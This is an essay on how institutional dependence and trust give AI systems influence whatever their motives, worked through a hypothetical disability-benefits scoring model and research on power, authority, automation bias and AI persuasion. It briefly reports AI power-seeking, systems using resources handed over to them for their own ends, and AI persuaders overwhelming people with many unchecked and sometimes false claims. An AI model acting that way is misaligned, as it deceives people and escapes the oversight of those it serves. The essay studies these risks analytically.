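# How institutional dependence and public trust give AI systems influence independent of their motivations

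## What does it mean for an AI system to have influence without wanting it?

Institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a good deal of their work. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives examples in *Automatic Authorities* (2024): public bodies use AI to help allocate healthcare, housing, welfare and visas; courts use it to inform decisions on detention and parole; and lenders use it to decide who gets a loan. In each case the system has influence, meaning that it affects what people or institutions believe, decide or do.

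Influence in this sense doesn't require anyone to intend it. An AI system can have influence because people depend on it and trust it, whatever the system is trying to do. *The Metaphysics of Trust* discusses a similar case that is popular with philosophers who write about trust. Immanuel Kant's daily walks were so regular that the citizens of Königsberg set their clocks by them. Kant influenced how they set their clocks even though he was only going for a walk.

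### Three routes to influence

There are at least three ways in which an AI system can come to matter.

An AI system may pursue influence, acting to gain or keep power either for its own sake or as a means to some other goal. Writers on AI safety call this power-seeking. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that an open-ended instruction as ordinary as "increase sales" is enough to push a system towards power, since power makes most goals easier to reach.

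Alternatively, somebody may use the system as an instrument. A government that tracks its citizens with face recognition gains influence through the software, but only the government intends this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to civilisational disaster, notes that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, because surveillance, prediction and persuasion extend the reach of whoever controls the systems. Introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an extreme version that worries Hadshar. A small elite with sufficiently capable AI might leave laws and elections in place on paper while these lose most of their force as checks.

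Finally, people may come to depend on the system and trust it. It does its job, they act on its output, and other ways of doing the job fall out of use. The output then determines matters that people used to decide, although neither the system nor anyone behind it aimed for this.

Surveys of AI risk make similar distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: humans who misuse AI, systems that pursue goals different from the intended ones, or complex interactions whose effects no single actor intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides them into misuse, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks that arise from wide deployment. These categories match the three routes only roughly, partly because a malfunction can occur without a motive. Both surveys also classify harms, whereas influence can be harmless or even welcome, because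 people who depend on a system may well be getting better decisions than before.

The routes can also combine. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, claims that future systems will not have to seize important parts of the economy, because humans will "hand over the keys". The systems will then be able to use those resources for their own purposes. In this account, dependence gives the system control of resources, and a motive determines how it uses them. But dependence and motive are logically separate. Evidence that an institution has handed over control is not yet evidence that the system wants anything, and the handover may matter a great deal even if the system wants nothing.

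### A benefits agency

Suppose a government agency pays a disability benefit and employs forty assessors to read each claim and decide whether it meets the rules. The agency buys an AI model from a software company, the model's *developer*. The agency is the *deployer*, the institution that uses the model. The model gives each claim a score that estimates how likely it is to meet the rules.

For the first few months, the assessors see the score but decide every claim themselves. The scores match the verdicts of the most careful assessors and arrive in seconds. The agency is short of money, so it dismisses thirty-four of the forty assessors and keeps six for appeals and unusual cases. Two years later, it pays nearly all claims with high scores and refuses nearly all claims with low ones.

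Nobody in this example wanted the model to run the agency. The managers wanted a smaller backlog, and the company wanted a contract. The model has no aim beyond scoring each claim. It does not plan from one claim to the next or care about its place in the agency. Yet if the next software update lowered the scores for back pain by a few points, some people with bad backs would lose their income, and quite possibly no one at the agency would notice.

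### Reliance, dependence and trust

Trust, reliance and dependence can all describe the agency's relation to its model, and the words overlap in ordinary speech and often in research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, used a taxonomy in which a single entry, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers trusting AI systems, relying on them, and becoming emotionally or materially dependent on them. Grouping them may be fine for ranking risks, but it is less useful for explaining how influence arises, because each of the three can be present without the others.

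*Reliance* means using a system's output as the basis for a decision or task. Anyone who gets up when the alarm clock rings relies on the clock. Because reliance is behaviour, an outsider can observe it. For example, an auditor at the agency could count how often the decision follows the score.

*Dependence* is how much worse off a party would be if the system stopped, given the alternatives it has. Suppose two colleagues drive to the same office every day, but one lives next to a tram stop and the other lives twenty miles from the nearest bus. They rely on their cars equally, but the second depends on hers far more. The agency's dependence on the model grew in the same way as its alternatives shrank. In the first months it could switch the model off and carry on with forty assessors. Two years later, switching it off would leave six people with the work of forty, even if the model had not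 changed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats some AI systems as actors in society, describes the far end of this process, where a system becomes so central to an institution that it is difficult to remove or replace. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this kind of dependence.

*Trust* is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Here it means readiness to accept a system's output without checking it, though many philosophers would require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also uses the alarm clock example. When the clock breaks, its owner may feel disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. On this view, which goes back to Annette Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it carries the possibility of betrayal (or at least of being let down), and only agents such as people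 can betray.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen accepts that account for one kind of trust but argues that people can have another kind towards ropes, calendars and the ground. People walking on firm ground think about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they examine the ground before each step, and so rely on it without trusting it. A writer in the New Statesman (2021) gives the example of an online shopping list shared with a spouse. The writer buys whatever is on the list, often without remembering who put it there, and calls such open access to one's own decisions both efficient and dangerous.

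Nguyen's sense of "trust" is the useful one for the benefits agency, because its managers can stop checking the model without thinking that it means well. He also treats trust as a disposition, which comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. A rough measure of it might be how often staff reopen a claim to check whether the score was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about trust in people, that beyond some threshold more monitoring means less trust.

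*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also warns against confusing trust with observed reliance, and the agency shows why. Its managers might depend heavily on the model and follow every score while privately doubting it, because six assessors cannot read all the claims. In the early months, when the agency still employed forty assessors and hardly depended on the model, managers might have trusted it enough to accept the scores without checking them. An auditor who counted only how often decisions followed scores could not tell these situations apart, although the first calls for more staff and the second mainly for more checking.

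### Power to and power over

Two senses of "power" matter here. *Power to* is ability, as when a person who learns to drive gains the power to travel. *Power over* is one party's standing ability to change another's options, prospects or beliefs, whether or not anyone uses it. A landlord who has never refused to renew a lease still has power over the tenants, who may think twice before complaining about the boiler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who describes power as a potentiality "that may never be actualized".

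Lazar uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to illustrate how power over someone can work. Alice works for a rival firm and wants Bob's corporate secrets. If she breaks his arm, she damages his prospects directly. If she threatens to break it unless he talks, she removes his option of staying silent and unhurt. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she influences his beliefs and desires. This last method involves no force and is the most like what a trusted adviser does.

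Influence is a difference that a person or thing actually makes, while power over others is an ability that may never be used. Kant influenced how people in Königsberg set their clocks. He could also have made much of the town late by leaving home an hour late, though it sounds odd to say that he had power over the town.

The benefits agency is a more serious case of the same problem. The model gives the agency the power to process more claims with fewer people, and its scores greatly affect claimants' prospects. Whether this gives the model power over claimants is open to dispute. Max Weber's classic definition of power refers to an actor carrying out "his own will", which on its face excludes the model. Lazar's conditions depend partly on effective control, meaning whether some person or body can in practice direct, correct or stop the system.

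### Motivation, leaving consciousness aside

A *motivation* here means a goal or preference that explains and guides a system's behaviour. A mouse that turns towards cheese has one, and the argument about influence does not depend on whether the mouse also has subjective experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise defines agency by what a system can do, such as representing how its actions lead to outcomes, and leaves experience out of the definition.

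Even when "wanting" is defined without reference to consciousness, the word is hard to apply. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. For example, a rock that blocks a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water. The paper concludes that whether a system meaningfully has a goal nearly always depends on a reference point that somebody has to choose.

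*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one workable test, which is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it had the chance to learn this. The rock fails, since it would sit there just the same in a wider pipe. The mouse passes. In the paper's example, it stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter swaps the odds on where the cheese lies, these two figures also swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. This is good reason to think that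 the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues use the test to distinguish influence that a system is trying to have from incidental influence. If the benefits agency's managers stopped using the scores to decide payments and merely filed them, the model would still give the same claim the same score. Its effect on who gets paid, and on who keeps a job as an assessor, is therefore incidental in this sense.

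Kenton and colleagues illustrate a complication with a thermostat. If somebody rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. The thermostat therefore passes the test only when considered together with the process that created it. Much the same is true of a model whose behaviour is fixed once training ends. So there is some goal-directedness around the benefits model, in the company's efforts to make the scores accurate, but none of it is aimed at influence over the agency. The answer would be less clear if the company trained each new version on whether the agency had renewed its contract.

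The benefits model is also simpler than many current products. Companies now sell "AI agents", a term with no accepted definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) characterises such systems partly by their acting as if they were pursuing an objective. An agent that books travel for a firm has a motivation in the relevant sense, which is to get the trip booked. It can still have influence that it does not aim at, for instance if the firm closes its travel desk and no remaining employee knows how to arrange a visa. A system can therefore have many goals and still have influence that does not come from them.

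### What the example leaves open

The worry is older than computers. In 1926 the American philosopher John Dewey wrote of people handling enormously powerful physical tools with a child's understanding of themselves. He said the tool then becomes a master and works "as if possessed of a will of its own". Lazar opens his chapter with this passage. Dewey attributed the tool's apparent will to people's failure to exercise their own.

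That is a fair picture of how the benefits agency might look to a claimant with a low score and no explanation, but it doesn't explain why losing thirty-four assessors should give anyone power over the agency, or how a few good months turned into a habit of not checking the model. It also leaves open how hard it would be for the managers to go back if they had second thoughts, how real institutions have fared when they tried, and whether it was the model, the agency or the company that refused the claimant. Whether something that wants nothing can hold power at all is a question for theorists, but a related practical question is whether the agency would be in more danger if the model did want to keep its place. One agency can get through a bad year. If hospitals, banks and ministries all made the same sensible-looking choice, could the result be a catastrophe that no person or machine intended,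 and what could any of them do beforehand to limit the influence of these systems?

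## How does dependence give one party power over another?

The benefits agency came to depend on its model by dismissing most of its assessors, although neither the model nor the company that made it had done anything new. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) explains how such a change on one side of a relationship can increase the other side's power.

### Power as the other side of dependence

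Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship between two parties, A and B, each a person or a group. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so saying that someone has power means little without saying over whom. Emerson thought that researchers went wrong when they treated power as something a person has, like height, and ranked a town's residents by it.

In Emerson's account, B depends on A when A's actions help B get something B wants. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about the goal and falls with how easily B could reach it without A. One of Emerson's examples is a builder who needs a loan. The builder depends more on the lender the more he wants the house, and less if there are other lenders. The cost of using an alternative also matters, so a rival who charged twice the interest would reduce his dependence only a little. Emerson left exactly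 how the importance of the goal and the availability of alternatives combine as a question for research.

He then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Everything on the right-hand side describes B: what B wants, where else B could get it, and what B would have to give up to do so. It does not include A's wishes. If every other lender in town closes, the remaining one gains power over the builder, possibly before it learns of the closures.

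Dependence usually runs in both directions, so B has some power over A as well. Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, but B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate and that B will agree to A's suggestions more often, even if none of the children understands what is happening.

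Some evidence supports the theory. Emerson briefly reports two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about belonging to it, and less when other groups would accept them. *Power use in cooperative competition* applied his ideas to complete records of fixtures and travel among amateur sports teams. The status teams wanted and the alternatives they had nearby helped explain whom they played and where. However, all of these people had goals of their own, so the findings do not directly show what happens when the stronger party has none.

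### Restoring the balance

Emerson expected lopsided relationships to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. But sometimes the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. Assessors who used to dispute the model's scores for back pain claims might come to think of a deserving claim as one that scores well. They would be happier, but the agency would still depend on the model just as much.

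Four kinds of change would restore the balance. In the playground example, B could lose interest in playing together, find other playmates, or make A value the friendship more by giving A status, for instance through praise. B and C could also deal with A as a single party, so that A could no longer turn from one to the other. Emerson sees the same process in the growth of organised labour.

Losing interest and finding alternatives both reduce B's own dependence, so they work whatever A is like. Giving status works only if A wants something that B can offer. A firm may keep a valued engineer by offering a grander title and a bonus, but a title would not make the benefits model more willing to serve the agency. Banding together also works only if A wants something, because it leaves A with no other source for it. Several benefits agencies could put pressure on the company this way because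 it wants their contracts, but they could not do the same to the model.

### Departments, mechanics and breweries

Much of Emerson's theory comes from research on small groups. In 1978 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik used similar ideas to develop resource dependence theory, which covers whole organisations. They argue that an organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource is important and has few other sources. A resource can be important even if the organisation spends little on it. An office may have a small electricity bill and still stop work within minutes of a power cut. Pfeffer and Salancik also consider how much discretion the other party has over who gets the resource and how they use it. The benefits model has no such discretion, but the company can withdraw the model, retrain it or raise its price.

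Dependence can also give power to people near the bottom of an organisation. In 1964, the French sociologist Michel Crozier described state-owned tobacco factories where fixed rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so production workers and managers needed their goodwill, although maintenance workers had little formal authority. The maintenance workers protected this position by keeping their knowledge to themselves, and written repair instructions disappeared from the plants.

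In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalls that he and four colleagues developed a general theory by combining other researchers' ideas with Crozier's suggestion that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces power inside organisations to the division of labour. On this theory, a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty that would otherwise trouble other departments, if their work depends on it (its centrality), and if nobody else could easily do its job.

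The team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same easily understood set of departments. Hickson says the results were clear. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, later used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory. The conditions seem to be a reasonable guide to who holds power, but how they work together is less certain.

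The benefits model meets all three. It estimates which claims meet the rules, the agency waits for its scores before paying, and most of the people who could do the work in its place have left. Crozier's mechanics had to work at staying irreplaceable, whereas the agency's own managers made the model hard to replace in their effort to save money.

The importance of a job to an organisation is easy to confuse with the difficulty of replacing whoever does it. Emerson asks whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics matters more to society, or because physicists are harder to replace. He suspects that scarcity is decisive. The agency is a simpler case, because scoring claims was just as important when forty people could do it.

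### Adapting without being asked

A party that depends on another will often adapt before the other demands anything. Political scientists call this "anticipated reactions" because the dependent party adjusts its plans to the response it expects. Charles Lindblom used the idea in "The Market as Prison" (1982) to explain why elected governments are so attentive to business interests.

Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the argument with a government that considers doubling the minimum wage overnight. If this would cause mass unemployment and capital flight, no party will do it, even if some voters like the idea. The punishment follows automatically when individual employers decide that hiring and investing are no longer profitable, whether or not they want to punish the government. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and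 our Inability to Think* adds that governments fall when unemployment is high, which gives ministers a reason to listen to business.

Business leaders sometimes state this risk openly. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. On Lindblom's account, ministers would have had much the same reason to worry if he had said nothing.

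Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose a manager proposes that assessors interview everyone who claims for chronic pain, but drops the idea when a colleague points out that the model cannot score interviews and that six people could not hold them all. The model has then influenced the agency's policy as well as its individual decisions. An auditor who studied every score would not detect this, because the proposal was dropped before it affected any claim.

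Dependence still leaves room for choice. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on capital with how often business loses political battles. *How does business power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) examines one such defeat, the collapse in 2018 of the Dutch government's plan to abolish a dividend tax. Abolishing the tax would have benefited several large multinationals. The paper also discusses Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's view that the prospect of lost investment is a signal that can rule out some policies but does not indicate which of the others a government should choose.

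*Is democracy a captive of capital?* (Majumdar, 1996) compares the United States and Sweden, which both relied on private investment and used generous tax incentives to encourage it between the 1930s and the 1980s. In the United States, the marginal effective tax rate on corporate investment fell from 61.2 per cent in 1952 to 24.6 per cent in 1982, while legal support for unions weakened overall. Sweden combined its incentives with laws that favoured workplace democracy. Countries under similar pressure can therefore respond differently. Similarly, the benefits agency cannot afford the interviews, but it can still decide how high a score a claim needs.

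A party can also have power because others believe they depend on it. Babic and colleagues cite Tasha Fairfield's argument that the structural power of business depends on how policy makers perceive it, whatever the actual impact would be. If the agency's managers overestimate how hard it would be to work without the model, they will still drop the interviews.

### How much error would the agency tolerate?

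A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how much difference the dismissals could make. Suppose the model's errors cost the agency money every month in appeals, compensation and mistaken payments. Its next best option is to return to human assessors. If it does so, it gives up the monthly saving *b* that the model offers over that option. It also pays a one-off switching cost *S*, which covers recruitment, training and disruption. The managers spread this cost over *T* months, the period within which they want a change to pay for itself. Keeping the model is then the cheaper choice as long as its errors cost less each month than

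L = b + S/T

Let *b* be 100,000 a month in some currency and *T* be 20 months. Before the dismissals, the cost *S* of going back to human assessors is 1 million, or 50,000 a month over 20 months, so the agency will tolerate losses of up to 150,000 a month. After the dismissals, going back would mean rebuilding a department, and *S* rises to 12 million. That is 600,000 a month, so the agency will tolerate losses of up to 700,000 a month.

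The model has not improved. If the agency could choose afresh, with no switching cost either way, it would reject the model once errors cost more than 100,000 a month. When errors cost between 100,000 and 700,000 a month, the agency is locked in, meaning that it keeps a system it would not choose again. Before the dismissals, the upper limit of this range was 150,000.

The losses managers will tolerate also depend heavily on their time horizon. If they planned over 60 months, the same 12 million would come to 200,000 a month, and they would tolerate losses of only 300,000 a month. If they had to break even within 10 months, they would tolerate 1.3 million a month. An agency that is short of money may well have to plan over short periods, which makes it more tolerant of a bad system.

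Like the right-hand side of Emerson's equation, the formula contains only facts about the dependent party. It also counts only that party's losses. If the model wrongly refuses a claimant, she may lose most of her income, but unless she appeals, the agency's accounts will show a saving. The limit also restrains managers only if they know what the errors cost. If they have stopped checking, the losses could pass 700,000 without anyone reconsidering the model.

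### A model cannot threaten to leave

These ideas are hard to apply to a machine like the benefits model, because it makes no demands that anyone could resist. Emerson defines power as the ability to overcome resistance, and says that it becomes visible "only if A makes some demand" that B would rather refuse. *Power dynamics in negotiation* (2005) notes that most conceptions of power build on Weber's definition, which also refers to resistance.

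The sociologist Willard Waller developed the principle of least interest in the 1930s while writing about courtship. It holds that the partner who cares less about continuing a relationship can dictate its terms. The principle works because the less interested partner could leave, and the other partner knows it. Emerson's dating example also relies on this kind of awareness. A young man who goes out with several women discovers that one of them is desperate to date, and he tests how far his advantage goes. A model that wants nothing has the least interest possible, but it cannot leave, discover that the agency needs it, or test its position, so its indifference does not give it the bargaining advantage Waller described.

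Farmers similarly depend on rain and plan around it, but it would be odd to say that rain could overcome their resistance. Emerson offered his equation as a premise about people and groups, who can make demands on one another. It does not show that something that cannot make demands has power over those who depend on it.

Much of the argument holds even if the model demands nothing. The agency drops the interviews and tolerates expensive errors because it lacks alternatives, just as farmers choose their crops to suit the rain. Dependence therefore helps to explain why the model's influence spreads into policy and is hard to undo, but it does not make that influence serve the model. A blackmailer who learned that the agency would tolerate losses of 700,000 a month would try to take nearly all of it. The model's errors might rise or fall, but the model has no reason to push them towards that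 limit.

The company, by contrast, can make demands. It wants money, can threaten to withdraw the model, and can estimate what returning to human assessors would cost the agency. If errors are costing the agency 150,000 a month, the company could raise its price by nearly 550,000 a month before the agency would be better off leaving. This gives the company power over the agency in Emerson's full sense, although the agency has some power in return if the company needs the contract. The company gained most of its advantage when the agency dismissed its own staff, whether or not anyone at the company wanted this.

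Dependence that nobody planned can also become a bargaining tool later. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* describes how businesses may stop investing mostly because of market forces, as in the crash of 2008, and then offer to invest again in exchange for policy changes. Once governments have seen this happen, the threat alone may be enough to win such changes. Similarly, if the benefits model broke down by accident for a week, the company would learn a lot about how much it could charge for it.

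## How does trust turn into influence?

A system can influence people who trust it, even if they could easily manage without it. If the benefits agency's forty assessors had accepted the model's scores without reading the files, those scores would have gone straight into the decisions.

Suppose the model wrongly scores one claim in twenty, and an assessor who reads the whole file catches nine out of ten wrong scores. If assessors read every file, the model's mistakes determine the outcome of about 1 claim in 200. If they read only one file in ten, its mistakes determine the outcome of about 9 in 200. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors affect nine times as many people in the second.

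### Expertise, position and liking

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven defined power as one person's potential to change another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and listed five bases for it. Two of these, reward and coercion, usually need supervision. A worker who obeys for fear of a fine, for example, may stop when the supervisor leaves. The other three usually work without supervision. Expert power comes from the belief that someone knows more, legitimate power from the belief that someone's position entitles them to decide, and referent power from liking or identifying with someone.

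Even without rewards, threats or supervisory authority, the benefits model can have something like expert power, because assessors remember how often its scores matched the verdicts of their most careful colleagues. The expertise need not be real, as long as people believe in it. Managers can add legitimate power by telling staff to follow the scores unless they can justify an exception. Referent power seems out of place in a scoring system, but less so in a chatbot. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a musician who said of her chatbot, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth."

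French and Raven defined influence in terms of another person's actions. But these three bases of power depend on what the follower believes, and people can hold such beliefs about a machine, rightly or wrongly.

### When a score replaces the file

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that when people accept an authority, its instruction replaces at least some of their other reasons for and against acting, rather than simply being added to them.

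A claim might have a low score but a supporting letter from a surgeon. One assessor treats the score as one piece of evidence, weighs it against the letter, and may well approve the claim. Her colleague treats the model as an authority in Raz's sense. He assumes the score already reflects the letter, so he refuses the claim without considering the letter himself.

A person may have a good reason to follow an authority's instruction without weighing the reasons for it again. Raz held that an authority should base its instructions on the reasons that already apply to the people it instructs, so anyone who weighed those reasons alongside the instruction would be counting them twice. He also held that authority is normally justified when following it helps people act on the right reasons better than relying on their own judgement would, though he later stressed that this isn't always enough.

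By that standard, the agency may have been right to defer to the model at first. But applying the standard means comparing the model's decisions with the ones people would have made without it. Once the assessors stop forming their own view of each claim, the agency has no new human decisions to compare with the model's scores. It may keep deferring after this is no longer justified, and nobody would be able to notice.

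Political philosophers use the term *de facto* authority for authority that exists in practice, whether or not it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state as having this authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey its rules because many of them think it has genuine authority. An AI model could have similar authority over assessors who would do better to trust their own judgment.

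Raz's account does not fit the model perfectly, because a score is an assertion about what is true, whereas Raz was mainly concerned with instructions about what to do. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) discusses Linda Zagzebski's defence of an authority over belief that parallels authority over action. The agency can avoid the question by making it a rule to pay claims with high scores. The score then works much like an instruction, although its authority comes from the agency.

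### Trusting a system through its institutions

Unlike assessors, most claimants never see the score, and some don't know it exists. In *Trust and Power*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated trust as a way of reducing complexity, because nobody could get through a day if they had to investigate everything they relied on. He distinguished trust in people, which grows out of familiarity, from trust in systems. A plane passenger, for example, knows nothing about the pilot but assumes that somebody licenses pilots and grounds the bad ones.

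*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) applies this idea to AI. It starts from a common model of trust in which a person judges whether a system is capable and well-meaning, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Ordinary citizens have trouble at every stage. They lack the expertise to assess an AI system and often don't know they have encountered one, so they can hardly estimate the risk. They also have little choice about accepting it. Knowles and Richards write that the public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI."

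Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can relate to AI only as a kind of institution, meaning the system of rules and enforcement that governs the organisations that make and use AI, not any one company or ministry. People judge it by what they can see, such as whether its representatives keep to its stated values and whether anyone punishes those who break the rules. They thought the public had good reason to distrust AI in 2021 because the rules were underdeveloped. Their remedy included documentation that outside auditors could examine.

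On this account, an institution can pass trust on to a system that the public has never heard of. A claimant who trusts the benefits agency may accept a refusal because she assumes that somebody there has tested whatever produced it. English courts have also trusted machines by default, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

However, a claimant who distrusts the model's scores gets the same refusal as one who trusts them. Her distrust makes a difference only if she appeals, votes or persuades others to object. Knowles and Richards similarly argue that companies will feel little commercial pressure from people who distrust AI but never chose to use it.

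The argument is theoretical, and part of it is out of date. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so a large part of the public uses AI directly and can decide whether to believe it. The argument still applies well to someone whose claim, visa or loan depends on a system that another party chose.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Followers of Baier would say that people can only rely on machines, while Nguyen would say that they can trust them. Knowles and Richards lean towards the sceptics and find it "oddly anthropomorphic" to credit machines with benevolence. One way round the problem is to treat trust in an AI system as trust in its developers, though Knowles and Richards note that this is also open to question.

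The philosophical dispute over whether people trust AI systems or only rely on them makes little difference to how an output becomes a decision. An assessor who pays a claim on a model's recommendation without opening the file gives the model the same influence either way.

The dispute matters more for what should count as a reason to stop checking. A friend's goodwill is some evidence of how she will behave in a situation neither of you has foreseen. A chatbot's friendly tone is much weaker evidence, and someone who mistakes it for goodwill may check less for a bad reason. The dispute also affects where people take their complaints. If the agency merely relied on its model, a wrong refusal is like a brake failure, and the claimant should look for whoever installed the system or failed to test it. If she thinks the model betrayed her, she may direct her anger at something that cannot be held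 accountable.

### How often people follow bad advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people let a chatbot's answer replace their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender." They used seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

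People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not.

The 79.8 per cent figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's effect, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, since Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. On balance, wrong advice led people to miss about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

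Yet this very unreliable chatbot helped overall. If it was right half the time, people with access to it would average about 51 per cent, better than people working alone. On these figures, it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. An institution that monitored only its average results would therefore see an improvement and have little reason to check more, even though its staff now did badly whenever the chatbot was wrong. The staff might not notice either, since people with access in the experiment rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without.

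People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, with the odds about three and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. This correlation doesn't prove that raising someone's trust would make them check less, but it is what one would expect if trust removes checking.

In a third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them straight away whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce surrender. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group,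 to 45.5 per cent, and by about 12 points in the unpaid group, to 30.7 per cent. The improvement may come more from harder thinking in general than from any specific resistance to the chatbot.

An older set of experiments comes closer to the agency's disability claims than survey puzzles do, and its results were different. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

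In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either the algorithm or the expert when it matched stereotypes about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

These null results are compatible with Shaw and Nave's findings, because the two teams made different comparisons. Shaw and Nave compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a human expert's. People may defer a good deal to machines without deferring more than they would to a human expert. The machine may still have far more influence than the expert, because an agency can consult it on every claim.

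### More claims than anyone can check

Raven later added information as a sixth base of power. Someone who accepts an argument because it seems sound no longer needs to trust whoever made it. This kind of influence doesn't rely on deference, and AI systems seem to be very good at it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI model. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debating champions, and some competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

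| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models' advantage apparently came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI model limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

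These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to roughly one every 23 seconds, too many for even a suspicious participant to look up. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot the false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other party had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People can therefore fail to check claims because they can't keep up, as well as because they trust the source.

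The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

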